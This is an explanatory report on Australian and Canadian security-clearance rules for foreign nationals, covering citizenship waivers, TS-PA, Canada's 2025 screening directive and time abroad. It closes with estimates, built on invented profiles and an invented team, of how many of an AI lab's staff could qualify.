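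Many applications from a lab should probably end at the condition about redesigning the role. If the French engineer can build and test a system on unclassified data and hand it to a cleared colleague to install, the sponsor has little reason to seek a waiver. The case for a waiver is stronger if the system behaves differently on the classified network and only he can diagnose why.

It is also hard to show that no citizen could do the job. A department may answer that Australia has plenty of machine-learning engineers, and the lab would have to explain why none of them could learn its system in time. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, set a useful precedent in 2016–17 when it recruited 11 foreign IT specialists who needed waivers, according to The Canberra Times' *Do cleaners really need security clearances*. ASIC explained that almost all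 its applications were proprietary products developed internationally and required people with long experience of running them. A lab could make much the same argument about its own models.

A conflict of interest depends on the role as well as the nationality. A French citizen might be acceptable for work on a health department's network but not on a submarine contract that a French company is bidding for.

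The citizenship condition favours people who are close to becoming citizens. A permanent resident who has already applied for citizenship fits it well. A permanent resident who has decided not to apply will struggle to meet it, and someone on a temporary visa does not meet it at all. A waiver may therefore work best for covering the last year or so before a valued employee becomes a citizen.

The sponsor must then write a risk assessment and give the case an overall risk rating. AGSVA's *Sponsoring a Non-Australian Citizen's Security Clearance* sets out what goes into the application form with it:

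- the candidate's details, the clearance level and the requirement to be waived
- immigration documents and evidence of education and work history
- the role's duties, title, classification and location
- the business case, including why the sponsor prefers this candidate
- approval from the accountable authority or the chief security officer

The sponsor emails the form to AGSVA before requesting the clearance. If AGSVA accepts the waiver, it notifies the sponsor and the vetting can begin. Even a person who holds a clearance from another Five Eyes government needs an approved citizenship waiver before AGSVA will transfer that clearance.

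### The limits of a waiver

A waiver lets AGSVA consider the candidate but does not guarantee a clearance. According to AGSVA's *Agency governance*, the agency still judges the candidate's honesty, loyalty and other character traits, and must resolve any doubt in the national interest. The French engineer's nationality can therefore count twice, first as a bar the sponsor waives and then as one of the external ties the vetting officer weighs.

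Vetting may still be easier than making the business case for a waiver. ANAO found that AGSVA granted the requested clearance in 99.88% of the cases it decided in 2015–17. This is only weak evidence about how a waiver candidate would do, because the figure excludes the many cases that ended in cancellation and few of the people it covers were foreign nationals. But it suggests that a lab should put most of its effort into the business case.

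The waiver covers only one role and lasts for a limited time. It doesn't carry over to a new position until the sponsor has carried out a review and submitted an updated risk assessment. This is awkward for a lab, where people often change teams and job descriptions go out of date within months. A citizen's clearance, by contrast, can usually be transferred to another government agency.

The sponsor also has to review every waiver each year to confirm that the sponsor still needs the person and that its precautions still suit the risk. By comparison, a citizen with a Baseline clearance goes 15 years between formal reviews. A citizenship waiver also doesn't lift the AUSTEO restriction.

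ANAO tested five agencies' use of waivers in 2015–17 and found that only Home Affairs fully complied with these rules. The other four could not show that they had reassessed their waivers every year, and managers at the Digital Transformation Agency had approved some without the authority to do so. The agencies agreed to correct this. A lab with someone on a waiver should still ask its sponsor who is responsible for the annual review, since the employee's access depends on paperwork the lab does not control.

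The government revises the framework containing these rules every year. It issued the current edition, Release 2026, on 1 July 2026, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Annual Release* (2026). The department's *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026) lists no changes to citizenship, checkable backgrounds or waivers, but the general update to personnel controls could include smaller amendments, and AGSVA's fact sheet on waivers predates the Release, having been published in March 2025. Before drafting a business case, a sponsor should therefore compare the fact sheet with the Release's eligibility requirements and Home Affairs' accompanying summary of changes. Release 2026 also tightens the restrictions on posting clearance details online, which a lab's recruiters and newly cleared staff should know before they update a LinkedIn profile.

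### How many people hold a clearance on a waiver

The best public figures are old, and they show that waivers were rare. According to the compliance report that Barnold Law quoted, 317 non-citizens held a clearance in 2016–17, less than 0.2% of more than 200,000 active clearances. ANAO counted 295,103 active clearances at the current levels in September 2017, which would put the share closer to 0.1%.

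Even 317 is probably too high. The same report showed citizenship waivers at NV1 rising from 47 to 175 in a year, but the Canberra Times traced most of the increase in non-citizens to ASIC, which had reported all its existing waivers instead of only the new ones. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the rules were loosened. ASIC had 120 waivers, 17 for staff and 103 for contractors and other temporary workers. Many of these people were cleaners and maintenance workers who had no access to ASIC's systems.

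ANAO's findings give another reason to doubt the official total of 317. ASIC had issued what it called "internal citizenship waivers" to 120 people who had neither a security clearance nor a proper eligibility waiver, and it had let some of them use its PROTECTED network. If the total includes them, the number of foreign nationals across the government who held a clearance was closer to 200.

Waiver rates differed widely between agencies. In 2016–17 Home Affairs reported six waivers in a workforce of more than 19,000, while the Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency reported four in a workforce of fewer than 150. These counts may include waivers for backgrounds that could not be checked as well as for citizenship, and four is very few to generalise from. But a small scientific body could plausibly need waivers more often, because it has fewer people to choose from for each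 specialist post. A government AI unit might be in a similar position.

Sponsors must still report the number and type of their active waivers, so the government should hold a current total. The published summary of the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) Assessment Report 2024–25* rates how well entities complied with the framework but does not give that total. Without a newer figure, a lab should not plan on more than one or two waivers for a project. A request for thirty would equal about a tenth of the whole government's reported total in 2016–17.

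### The highest clearance: from PV to TS-PA

Australia is replacing PV with a new clearance called TOP SECRET-Privileged Access (TS-PA). The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, vets candidates for it through a dedicated authority. *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill 2023* (Ferris, 2023), a briefing for members of parliament, explained that the legislation would make ASIO centrally responsible for issuing and maintaining the clearance. AGSVA remains responsible for Baseline, NV1 and NV2 clearances.

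The main reason for the change was that each agency carried out PV a little differently, which made it slow for cleared people to move between them. The Department of Defence (2025) expects TS-PA to let them move without fresh vetting. The legislation also let ASIO assess clearance holders continuously and discuss their suitability with their sponsoring agencies, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *ASIO Amendment Bill 2023*. ANAO reported that AGSVA had been reluctant to share concerns about clearance holders outside Defence because it feared breaching privacy law.

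TS-PA's replacement of PV is well under way but incomplete. In November 2025, Defence said TS-PA had already replaced PV as the highest clearance. But AGSVA's *Classification levels* still lists both and describes TS-PA as PV's eventual replacement. The Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Government Personnel Security Adjudicative Standard 2026* (2026), the guide vetting agencies use to judge suitability, also still covers PV.

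These accounts are compatible if new candidates at the top level now go to ASIO while existing PV holders keep their clearances. Defence told PV holders that they did not need to do anything and would probably transfer at their next review, starting no earlier than 2026. Since PV reviews fall every seven years, someone who passed one in 2025 might still hold PV in 2032. A lab that needs someone cleared at this level should ask the sponsor which clearance the contract requires, because a different agency vets for each.

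It is unclear from public guidance whether a foreign national can get a waiver at the top level. AGSVA's general rule allows a sponsor to waive either requirement and does not exclude any clearance, so on its face it covers PV. TS-PA has its own standard, which is apparently classified. A member of the public described it that way when requesting a copy in September 2024 (Attorney-General's Department, *Freedom of Information Request FOI24/458*, 2024). Until a sponsor with access to the standard can confirm the rule, a lab should assume that only citizens can fill these posts. Even if a waiver is possible, it may be of little use, because the most sensitive material is also the most likely to carry a nationality caveat.

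## Checking a candidate against the Canadian rules

A foreign national can hold a Canadian Secret clearance without a waiver. If the French engineer had spent his twelve years in Toronto as a permanent resident, he would be eligible because Canadian records would cover the whole period under review. If his colleague were a Canadian citizen just back from six years in California, she would have to document those six years. Her citizenship would not help her at Secret level, but she would be eligible for Top Secret and he would not.

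The rules come from the *Directive on Security Screening*, which took effect on 6 January 2025 and replaced a standard dated October 2014. Some guidance for companies, such as Public Services and Procurement Canada's overview of personnel screening, still cites the old standard. A lab will mostly deal with that department's Contract Security Program (CSP), which handles screening for about 90% of federal contracts with the private sector, according to the Government of Canada.

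### What each level requires

Secret builds on the checks for Reliability status, and the higher levels build on Secret.

| Level | Checks | Canadian citizenship | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability status | Identity, 5 years of background, qualifications, references, credit, criminal record | Not required | 10 years |
| Secret | Reliability checks, 10 years of background, CSIS security assessment | Not required | 10 years |
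| Enhanced Secret | Secret checks, internet search, wider police records, security questionnaire or interview | Not required | 10 years |
| Top Secret | Enhanced Secret checks, plus foreign travel, passports, assets and military service | Required | 5 years |
| Enhanced Top Secret | Top Secret checks, polygraph | Required | 5 years |

Enhanced Secret is for security and intelligence work, so an engineer who builds a search tool for Secret police files might need it. Lab staff who administer systems may need an ordinary Secret clearance even if they never open a Secret document, because Secret is the lowest level for which the directive lists administrator access. Reliability status covers only user-level access to systems that hold Protected A or B information.

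David Morrison, an adviser to the prime minister, indicated to MPs in October 2026 that officials had recently begun running internet searches on Secret candidates, according to The Canadian Press' *National security screening system can be strengthened, senior adviser to Carney says* (2026). The change followed the arrest in Belgium of a Canadian intern at NATO on espionage allegations. More changes may follow, since the public safety minister was reviewing recommendations from CSIS and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to The Canadian Press' *Security screening mostly ‘unimpeachable’ but ‘there are gaps’* (2026).

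An internet search could help an AI researcher as well as harm one. Under the directive, the search is partly meant to confirm what the candidate put on the form, and ten years of conference papers and university staff pages would support many of the dates given there. But a co-author at a foreign military university might raise questions. If the search finds adverse information, officials must take reasonable steps to check it and let the candidate see a summary and respond before they decide.

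### Ten years of history, wherever the candidate lived

Neither the directive nor the CSP's current guidance sets a minimum number of years of residence in Canada. A Secret clearance requires ten years of history that officials can verify, but the candidate may have spent those years anywhere. An older Government of Canada guide said candidates should have lived in Canada long enough for meaningful checks, but added that too little residence "in and of itself is not necessarily a barrier". A lab that treats the ten years as a residence requirement will rule out people who could qualify.

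The CSP's identity rules also provide for candidates who have only just arrived. Under Public Services and Procurement Canada's *About identity verification requirements*, a temporary foreign worker can prove their identity with a foreign birth certificate, a foreign passport and a work visa. An asylum seeker can also apply, but the company must stop the process if the applicant cannot produce the required documents. These rules cover every level of screening, so they do not show how many people on work permits obtain Secret clearance.

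### How to account for time abroad

Under the directive, a candidate must account for any period of more than six months in a row outside Canada. The CSP also applies this rule to stays of exactly six months. Separate stays are not added together, so a student who did three separate four-month internships in Seattle would not trigger the requirement, though officials would still verify the internships as part of the student's history.

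The candidate has to show what they were doing abroad and whether they have a criminal record there. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat accepts one or more of the sources below as evidence of what they were doing, and officials must judge how adequate and reliable each one is. The last column lists the difficulties a lab's staff would probably have.

| Source | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|
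| Letter from the foreign country's embassy in Canada | The embassy may know little about a private citizen |
| Letter from the Canadian embassy in that country | The embassy may never have dealt with the candidate |
| Letter from a foreign university | It covers only the years of study |
| Police letter or certificate | Some countries do not issue one |
| Credit summary from a foreign financial institution | It shows little about anything except money |
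| Work abroad for the Canadian government or armed forces | Few lab employees have done any |
| Information from a partner country's screening agency | Canada needs an arrangement with that country |
| Other sources that account for the person's activities | Officials decide what is sufficient |

The list does not include a letter from a private employer, the evidence an AI researcher is most likely to have, so such a letter would have to count among the other sources. The Contract Security Program's *Out-of-country verification scenario*, a worked example for companies, does require proof of employment or study as well as police documents. The engineer back from California should therefore collect payslips and a letter confirming her dates of employment, preferably before her old manager leaves.

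A police certificate is one way of accounting for time abroad, but most candidates need one anyway because it is the default evidence for the criminal record check. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Out-of-country verifications* sets out the procedure for company staff. The candidate gets a certificate from each country where they lived for six months or longer, and that country's embassy or high commission in Canada authenticates it. Anyone who lived in the United States must also send fingerprints to the Federal Bureau of Investigation. If a certificate is in neither English nor French, a certified translator registered with a recognised Canadian body must translate it.

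The government does not reimburse the candidate's costs. A lab could presumably offer to pay them, which seems fair if it is asking someone to gather papers from three countries for a contract.

The worked example follows a fictional employee who has lived in the United States, studied in Belgium for a year and taught English in Saudi Arabia for eight months. The CSP begins its assessment only once it has every document, so the start date depends on the slowest of the three countries.

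Some candidates can usually skip this paperwork. If a candidate was abroad working for the Canadian government, the CSP confirms the time directly with the federal organisation concerned. It also does not usually ask for documents from someone with a valid clearance from a foreign government with which it has a bilateral security agreement. This exemption might help a researcher who moves from London to Toronto with a current SC. But the clearance must still be valid, and a British sponsor has to report that the holder has left, so the lab should speak to the CSP before the transfer.

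A newcomer may also have no usable Canadian credit report. In that case, the department gives the candidate a questionnaire about their finances.

### When a police certificate is unavailable or dangerous to request

If a country does not issue police certificates, or if requesting one would put the candidate at undue risk, the directive allows officials to consider other sources. These must be good enough to establish whether the candidate was involved in crime and to assess the risk from any past convictions.

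In the worked example, the Saudi authorities refuse to send a certificate. The company security officer sends the CSP proof of the refusal and asks what the candidate may submit instead. The CSP decides case by case, so a candidate who collects substitutes before asking may spend weeks on the wrong ones. Officials may want to verify the substitutes, so the candidate should include contact details and keep the originals.

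If requesting a document would be dangerous, the candidate explains the circumstances to the CSP, which then tells them what to provide. Suppose a researcher left her country after criticising its government, and her parents still live there. Requesting a police certificate could draw the authorities' attention to her, and perhaps to her parents, so she should write to the CSP before contacting anyone at home. A letter from her country's embassy or the local police, both usual substitutes, would be no safer because it would involve the same government. A university letter, bank records or a letter from the Canadian embassy would be safer, though a state university might also report the request.

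People from countries with no embassy in Canada face a separate problem, because an embassy must authenticate the certificate. Iran, for example, had no embassy there after Canada expelled its diplomats in 2012. Such a candidate would presumably need the CSP's permission to use other documents, even if the police at home would issue a certificate.

### Refusal for lack of information

The most important rule for recent migrants concerns the CSIS security assessment. CSIS first considers whether it has enough information to support a decision. If it does, it assesses whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the candidate has engaged, is engaging or may engage in activities that threaten Canada's security.

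A candidate can fail at the first step even if nothing adverse is known about them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to treat too little information for the CSIS assessment as a possible ground for refusal. If CSIS has enough information and finds nothing adverse, that counts in the candidate's favour. A clean result helps a researcher who grew up in Halifax, but the department may refuse one who arrived in Canada two years ago, on the ground that CSIS has too little information about her.

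Complete documents may not solve this problem. A university letter can prove that someone studied physics abroad from 2017 to 2021, but it can't show whether an intelligence service approached her there. CSIS would need information from someone in a position to know, and Canada exchanges screening information only with certain countries. A researcher who spent seven years in Britain before three in Canada probably has a better chance of being cleared than one who spent those seven years in a country with no such arrangement, even if both have the same nationality and equally complete documents. The rule applies to Canadian citizens too, so a citizen who has spent most of the past ten years abroad could also fail.

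Under the directive, departments must consider insufficient information as a ground for refusal, but they do not have to refuse. The CSP is stricter in its worked example, where it warns companies that officials will refuse the clearance if they or their partners cannot account for the person's history or time abroad. The CSP published the example on 11 December 2024, just before the directive took effect, and may have softened its practice since. A lab should still plan for the stricter version, because most of its staff would go through the CSP.

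The published rules do not specify how many years of checkable history are enough. But the ten-year period moves forward, so the gap shrinks while the person stays in Canada. Someone who arrived in January 2022 will have five years of Canadian history in January 2027. That would cover the whole background period for Reliability status, which involves no CSIS assessment, but only half the period for Secret.

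The ground also fits poorly with the directive's general test for refusal, which requires credible evidence that casts doubt on someone's reliability or loyalty. A lack of records is not obviously evidence against either. A rejected candidate might argue this on review, although the department could reply that the directive specifically mentions insufficient information.

### The interview before a decision

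When information is missing or adverse, the resolution-of-doubt procedure requires an interview before the department decides. If adverse information came from CSIS or from RCMP police records, the department must consult that agency before including the information in the summary it gives the candidate. The department leaves out anything that it cannot disclose for national security reasons, that could endanger someone, or that privacy law exempts from disclosure. It may also carry out further checks with the candidate's consent.

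If the problem is missing information, the candidate's own account will help most when it includes details officials can check. Someone who spent 14 months freelancing in Lisbon could bring tax returns, invoices and former clients' phone numbers. Without any of this, the department would probably still lack the information it needs, however sincerely the candidate described those months.

A candidate can do more about adverse information. Officials must consider how serious and how recent it is, whether the candidate was open about it, and any social, economic or cultural circumstances the candidate raises. For example, large monthly transfers abroad might look like a sign of financial pressure until the candidate explains that they support her parents, as is normal in her family.

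The CSP may interview company staff itself if concerns arise, or simply to discuss time spent abroad. Under Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contract Security Manual effective August 13, 2020* (2020), the CSP generally does not share what the candidate tells it with the company security officer. There are exceptions, but staff can usually discuss a debt or a family problem without their employer hearing about it.

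### Conditions, refusals and rights of review

A department can grant a clearance with conditions if it has shown that it needs the person and the conditions would reduce the risk enough. It might limit the person to certain systems or working hours, add monitoring, or make the clearance valid for only one post. It cannot use conditions as a substitute for the normal checks, and it must review them at least once a year.

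Conditions can also restrict access to other governments' secrets, which a department may not share with the person unless the foreign government consents in writing. This could seriously limit a project that uses American or British intelligence. Canada once had a similar arrangement for foreign nationals. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 2*, an archived part of its old industrial security manual, describes clearances "with restrictions" that could give non-citizens access to classified material from their own country. The 2025 directive does not put non-citizens at Secret level in a separate category, but a lab should ask the CSP whether it still restricts them in practice.

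If the department refuses, it must notify the candidate in writing within ten days and give its reasons and the information behind them, except what the law or national security prevents it from disclosing. Within ten business days, it must also explain the candidate's rights of review. Everyone the department refuses has these rights, including applicants.

Under the directive, each department identifies the right review body. One possibility is the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog that investigates certain complaints about denied clearances, including when someone loses a government contract solely because of the denial. It is less clear whether the agency could help a lab employee whose employer moves them to another project. The agency makes recommendations but cannot grant a clearance. The candidate can also ask the Federal Court to review the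 decision.

The department cancels an application, rather than refusing it, if it cannot verify the candidate's identity or if the candidate does not supply required information. It must explain rights of review when it refuses, revokes or suspends a clearance, so a candidate whose application it cancels may have no decision to challenge. Before advising the employee, a lab should find out whether the department refused or cancelled the application.

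### The citizenship rule at Top Secret

Only Canadian citizens can now obtain a Top Secret or Enhanced Top Secret clearance, and the rule covers contractors as well as government employees. If a department cannot verify a candidate's citizenship, it cancels the application.

The rule does not exclude people with a second nationality, though officials do examine a candidate's foreign passports and assets at this level. A permanent resident can generally apply for citizenship after spending 1,095 days in Canada during the previous five years. The French engineer has probably met that condition, and France would let him keep his French nationality. If the lab expects to need him for Top Secret work, he could apply for citizenship now.

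The directive gives a transitional period to non-citizens who were already in Top Secret posts when it took effect. They count as meeting the citizenship requirement while they keep a valid clearance at the same level, until 6 January 2030 at the latest. This does not apply to anyone who applies for a new clearance or whose existing clearance is being upgraded or downgraded at these levels.

It is unclear whether such a clearance can be renewed before 2030. Suppose a permanent resident's Top Secret clearance expires in March 2027. The directive's wording seems to allow her to renew it, because a renewal is neither an upgrade nor a downgrade and is arguably not a new clearance. But *Modernizing Security Screening in the Government of Canada* (2025), from the defence department's Director General Defence Security, tells staff that non-citizens can keep a clearance until it expires and must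 then become citizens, and the Government of Canada repeated this in April 2026. On that reading, she would lose her clearance almost three years earlier than on the first. She should ask the department responsible for her contract which reading it follows, and avoid changing employers until she knows whether the move would require a new clearance.

### Exceptions and temporary access

The President of the Treasury Board, a government minister, can grant temporary exceptions to the directive case by case. This power presumably extends to the citizenship rule, since it covers the directive's standards and procedures as well as its main text. The head of the department that needs the person, not the lab, must seek the minister's approval, in consultation with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The directive sets no criteria for granting exceptions, so a lab should not count on getting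 one when it bids for a contract.

A department's chief security officer can instead authorise temporary access for up to four months. The department must have an operational need that nobody with the right clearance can meet, and a risk assessment must show that this need outweighs the risk. The French engineer might qualify if a model failed on a Secret system and only he could repair it. He would have to sign an agreement limiting what he could see. Temporary access cannot cover Enhanced Top Secret material, Protected C information or compartmented information, which requires separate admission on top of a clearance.

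### Nationality rules for the company itself

The company security officer or an alternate submits each screening request, and both must be employees based in Canada. The *Contract Security Manual* also requires them to be Canadian citizens, but the Government of Canada's *Appointing a security officer* allows permanent residents case by case. A small Toronto office staffed mainly by recent arrivals could struggle to fill these roles, especially because the company security officer needs a clearance at the same level as the company's.

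The CSP also looks at who owns the company. Under the manual, a company is ineligible if its foreign owners come from a country outside NATO or without a bilateral security agreement with Canada. American ownership should not automatically disqualify a company, though the CSP may still assess how much influence the parent has. A lab with Gulf investors should ask early whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

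A Canadian subsidiary needs its own clearance, even if its parent already has one. If the subsidiary wants to keep classified material at its office, the parent must hold a clearance at the same level or be excluded from that material. If the parent is excluded, an engineer in Toronto who finds a fault in the model on a classified system could not show the relevant files to the colleagues in San Francisco who trained the model.

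## Estimating how many of a lab's staff could be cleared

An employer can check one candidate against the British, Australian or Canadian rules fairly quickly. But to bid for a contract, or to judge a proposal that everyone with access to a model's weights must hold a clearance, it needs to know what share of a team could qualify. That depends mainly on each person's current citizenship and recent residence, and research on AI workers seldom covers either. Most studies use country of birth or first degree instead, probably because both are easier to find online.

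### Where AI researchers come from

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a 2025 study by Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tracks 100 researchers who had taken their first degree in China and were working at American universities or companies in 2019. They came from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

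Most of the 87 have presumably lived in the United States for at least six years. If foreign researchers in London stay as long, the five years' residence that British sponsors commonly ask for at SC would delay most of them but not exclude them permanently. The study does not show how many of the 87 have become American citizens, which would matter most under a rule like Australia's. It also covers people who were already publishing at a top conference in 2019. Many of a lab's present staff were at school or university then and have had less time to build up residence anywhere.

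*Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank, covers company founders. It found that 25 (60%) of the 42 American companies on Forbes magazine's 2025 list of 50 promising AI startups had at least one founder born abroad. These founders came from 25 countries, led by India with nine and China with eight. The 60% is a share of companies, so a firm with one immigrant among seven founders counts the same as a firm whose founders all came from abroad. An employer therefore cannot use it to estimate what share of people would qualify for clearance.

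The figures for Meta's superintelligence team, formed in 2025, are more striking but cover very few people. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced the team were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a company memo. Someone later posted a list of 44 staff on social media, claiming to have got it from an anonymous employee. Half of the 44 were from China, according to NDTV's *List of 44 people in Meta's superintelligence team revealed*, and 75% were first-generation immigrants, according to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*. The list is weak evidence, and even the memo describes star recruits rather than the engineers who run the company's systems. But star recruits may be the hardest for a lab to replace if they could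 not get a clearance.

### Why birthplace and degree are poor guides to citizenship

An immigrant may have become a citizen decades ago. For example, IFP counts Elon Musk as an immigrant founder of OpenAI because he was born in South Africa, but he has been an American citizen since 2002. It also counts Ilya Sutskever, who was born in the Soviet Union, which no longer exists, so his birthplace does not show his current nationality. About 70% of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers were born outside the United States, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The share who would fail an American citizenship requirement must be lower, but this figure does not show how much lower.

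Country of degree has the same problem, and it is also less reliable where many undergraduates come from abroad. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European technology policy think tank Interface, used about 1.6 million online profiles of AI workers and treated the country of a person's university degree as their country of origin. This works reasonably well in the United States and India, where 4% and under 0.5% of undergraduates come from abroad, but much less well in Britain (18%) and Australia (as high as 28%). A student from Mumbai who took a first degree in Sydney and stayed would count as Australian, even if she were still on a visa, and an Australian who took his first degree at Stanford and came home would count as American.

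Interface's figures are more useful for showing how quickly the mix changes. Between April 2024 and September 2025, the share of AI workers in the United States with Chinese degrees fell from 10.6% to 7.7%, while the share with Indian degrees rose from 15.6% to 19.0%. A lab that estimated the share of its staff eligible for clearance two years ago should probably update that estimate.

### Figures for Britain, Canada and Australia

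Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), commissioned by the British government, collected nationality data from AI employers. It found that non-UK nationals held 27% of AI roles, down from 32% in 2020, and 17% of senior ones. On these figures, nearly three-quarters of AI staff in Britain would meet even a citizens-only rule.

The survey is a poor guide to a frontier lab, though. Gardiner & Theobald sent it to 3,940 organisations, of which 119 chose to respond and 92 answered the question about nationality. Nearly half of the respondents had fewer than ten employees, only eight had 250 or more, and a fifth developed no AI themselves but bought it from others. A small consultancy has less reason to recruit overseas than a lab that trains its own models. Thirteen firms described problems with overseas recruitment, and two of them mentioned security clearance. Several others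 said in interviews that government and defence work often required candidates to have lived in the UK for a certain period.

Figures for the London offices of the frontier labs are hard to find, so outsiders have to use broader ones. Bucher (2026) reports in *Payrolled employments by nationality* that non-UK nationals held 43% of the payroll jobs of London residents in December 2025, compared with 20% across the UK. The London figure covers every industry, including hospitality and social care, and it overstates the number of foreign citizens. According to the Migration Observatory, a research centre at the University of Oxford, the tax data record people who were foreign when they received a National Insurance number, even if they have since become British. The London Datastore, which published the full analysis, notes that one person may hold several of the jobs.

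The data that most closely match a lab come from Deel, which runs payroll for other employers and records their workers' citizenship. In *The UK talent map*, its economist Thomas (2026) looked at UK-based staff of startups that were founded between 2020 and 2025 and had raised at least $100 million. Foreign citizens made up 33.3% of these staff. They were also more likely to do technical work, with 18% working in AI engineering, compared with 6% of British citizens.

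Together, these figures imply that most of the AI engineers are foreign. In a startup with 100 foreign and 200 British employees, Thomas's rates would give 18 foreign and 12 British AI engineers, so 60% of the AI engineers would be foreign. If only British citizens could be cleared, two-thirds of the company would be eligible but only two-fifths of its AI engineers. A company-wide average can be badly misleading if the clearance requirement applies mainly to the people who build the models.

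The 60% is a rough figure. Deel's customers probably hire abroad more than most companies, and Thomas does not give the number of startups or people in the British group. Deel may also count some dual nationals as foreign, because it compares the citizenship on file with the country where the person lives or has a contract. The list excludes Google DeepMind, the best-known London lab, because it was founded too early, in 2010.

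Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts people in Canada and Australia who publish AI research, file patents or produce models, but does not give their nationality. It found 31,450 in Canada and 14,540 in Australia, compared with 34,370 in the UK. Stanford HAI also tracks arrivals minus departures, which in 2025 averaged about plus 5 for Britain, minus 7 for Canada and minus 2 for Australia. There may be much more movement than these small net figures show. If 107 long-settled researchers left Canada and 100 newcomers arrived, the net figure would be minus 7, but Canada would have 100 more people with little or no Canadian history to check.

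The counts are national, so they do not show how Toronto, Montreal or Sydney differs from the rest of its country. A lab with an office in one of those cities will learn far more from its own personnel records than from any of these studies.

### Six invented profiles under six rules

The six engineers below are hypothetical, and "host" means whichever of the three countries the engineer works in. None has adverse information on file, and none of their posts is reserved for citizens.

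- The lifelong resident is a citizen who has never lived abroad.
- The returned citizen came back a few months ago after six years in California. She has payslips, tax returns and referees for nearly all of that time.
- The naturalised citizen moved from Brazil eight years ago. A university and a former employer can confirm what she did in the two years before that.
- The permanent resident has lived in the host country for eleven years and has not become a citizen.
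- The allied national comes from another Five Eyes country and has lived in the host country for four years.
- The recent arrival came a year ago from a state that the host treats as hostile.

In the table, "eligible" means the person meets the citizenship rule and any published or customary figure for residence or checkable history, though they could still fail vetting. "Discretionary" means an official would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough. "Excluded" means the citizenship rule bars the person unless the government makes a formal exception, such as an Australian eligibility waiver.

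| Profile | SC | DV | NV1 | PV | Canadian Secret | Canadian Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong resident citizen | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Citizen back after six years in California | Discretionary | Discretionary | Eligible | Eligible | Discretionary | Discretionary |
| Naturalised citizen, eight years | Eligible | Discretionary | Eligible | Discretionary | Discretionary | Discretionary |
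| Permanent resident, eleven years | Eligible | Eligible | Excluded | Excluded | Eligible | Excluded |
| Allied national, four years | Discretionary | Discretionary | Excluded | Excluded | Discretionary | Excluded |
| Recent arrival from a hostile state | Discretionary | Discretionary | Excluded | Excluded | Discretionary | Excluded |

The British columns contain no exclusions because the general rules for SC and DV do not require citizenship and treat a lack of residence as a factor to weigh. Australia excludes every non-citizen at both levels. Canada's rules are closer to Britain's at Secret and to Australia's at Top Secret.

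The difference between the three countries is clearest for the permanent resident. Like the French engineer in the earlier examples, he has lived in the host country long enough for DV and Canadian Secret but is excluded even from NV1. At a lab with offices in all three countries, his chances of being cleared would depend on which office he joined.

The returned citizen, like the engineer back from California described earlier, has the opposite problem. She meets both Australian tests, but in Britain the result depends on how the sponsor counts residence. *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, from the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs, says applicants normally need five continuous years in the UK immediately before they apply, which would rule her out. In Canada, it depends on whether CSIS can get enough information about her from the United States.

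Her "eligible" marks for Australia may be less reliable than they look. Australia limits unverifiable history to 12 months, so she has a fixed number to work with, whereas the British and Canadian tests depend on an official's view of the evidence. But an Australian vetting officer could still doubt a payslip or fail to reach a referee, and the months affected would count towards the limit.

The naturalised citizen's eight years of residence exceed the five needed for SC but fall short of the usual ten for DV. For NV1, her two documented years in Brazil complete the ten-year period. PV is harder because AGSVA looks back to her sixteenth birthday and would have to verify most of her adult life in Brazil. A Canadian Secret clearance is less certain for her than for the permanent resident, although she is a citizen and he is not, because Canadian records cover all ten of his years but only eight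 of hers.

A passport from an allied country doesn't help the four-year resident in Australia, where he would still need a citizenship waiver. In Britain and at the Canadian Secret level, it helps indirectly, because vetters are more likely to get useful answers from his home government.

Although the decision on the recent arrival is discretionary, a lab should assume that he will not get a clearance for now, even in Britain. His one year of residence is below the Cabinet Office's range, and neither British vetters nor CSIS could easily find out about his life before that.

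### An invented team of 100

Suppose a lab has a team of 100 with the following mix:

- 30 lifelong resident citizens
- 10 returned citizens
- 10 naturalised citizens
- 10 permanent residents
- 25 allied nationals
- 15 recent arrivals from hostile states

These numbers are invented too. Half the team is foreign, which is between the one-third Thomas found across whole startups and the 60% her figures imply for AI engineers. The split within each half is a guess. A real team would include foreign nationals from many countries that are neither close allies nor hostile, such as India and Brazil.

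If everyone in a group gets the same result as the matching profile, the totals are as follows.

| Rule | Eligible | Discretionary | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| DV | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| NV1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| PV | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Canadian Secret | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Canadian Top Secret | 30 | 20 | 50 |

SC and NV1 each make 50 people eligible, and 40 of them, the lifelong residents and naturalised citizens, are eligible for both. The other ten are permanent residents under Britain's SC rules but returned citizens under Australia's NV1 rules. A lab that built a cleared team in London and tried to copy it in Sydney would have to change a fifth of the profiles.

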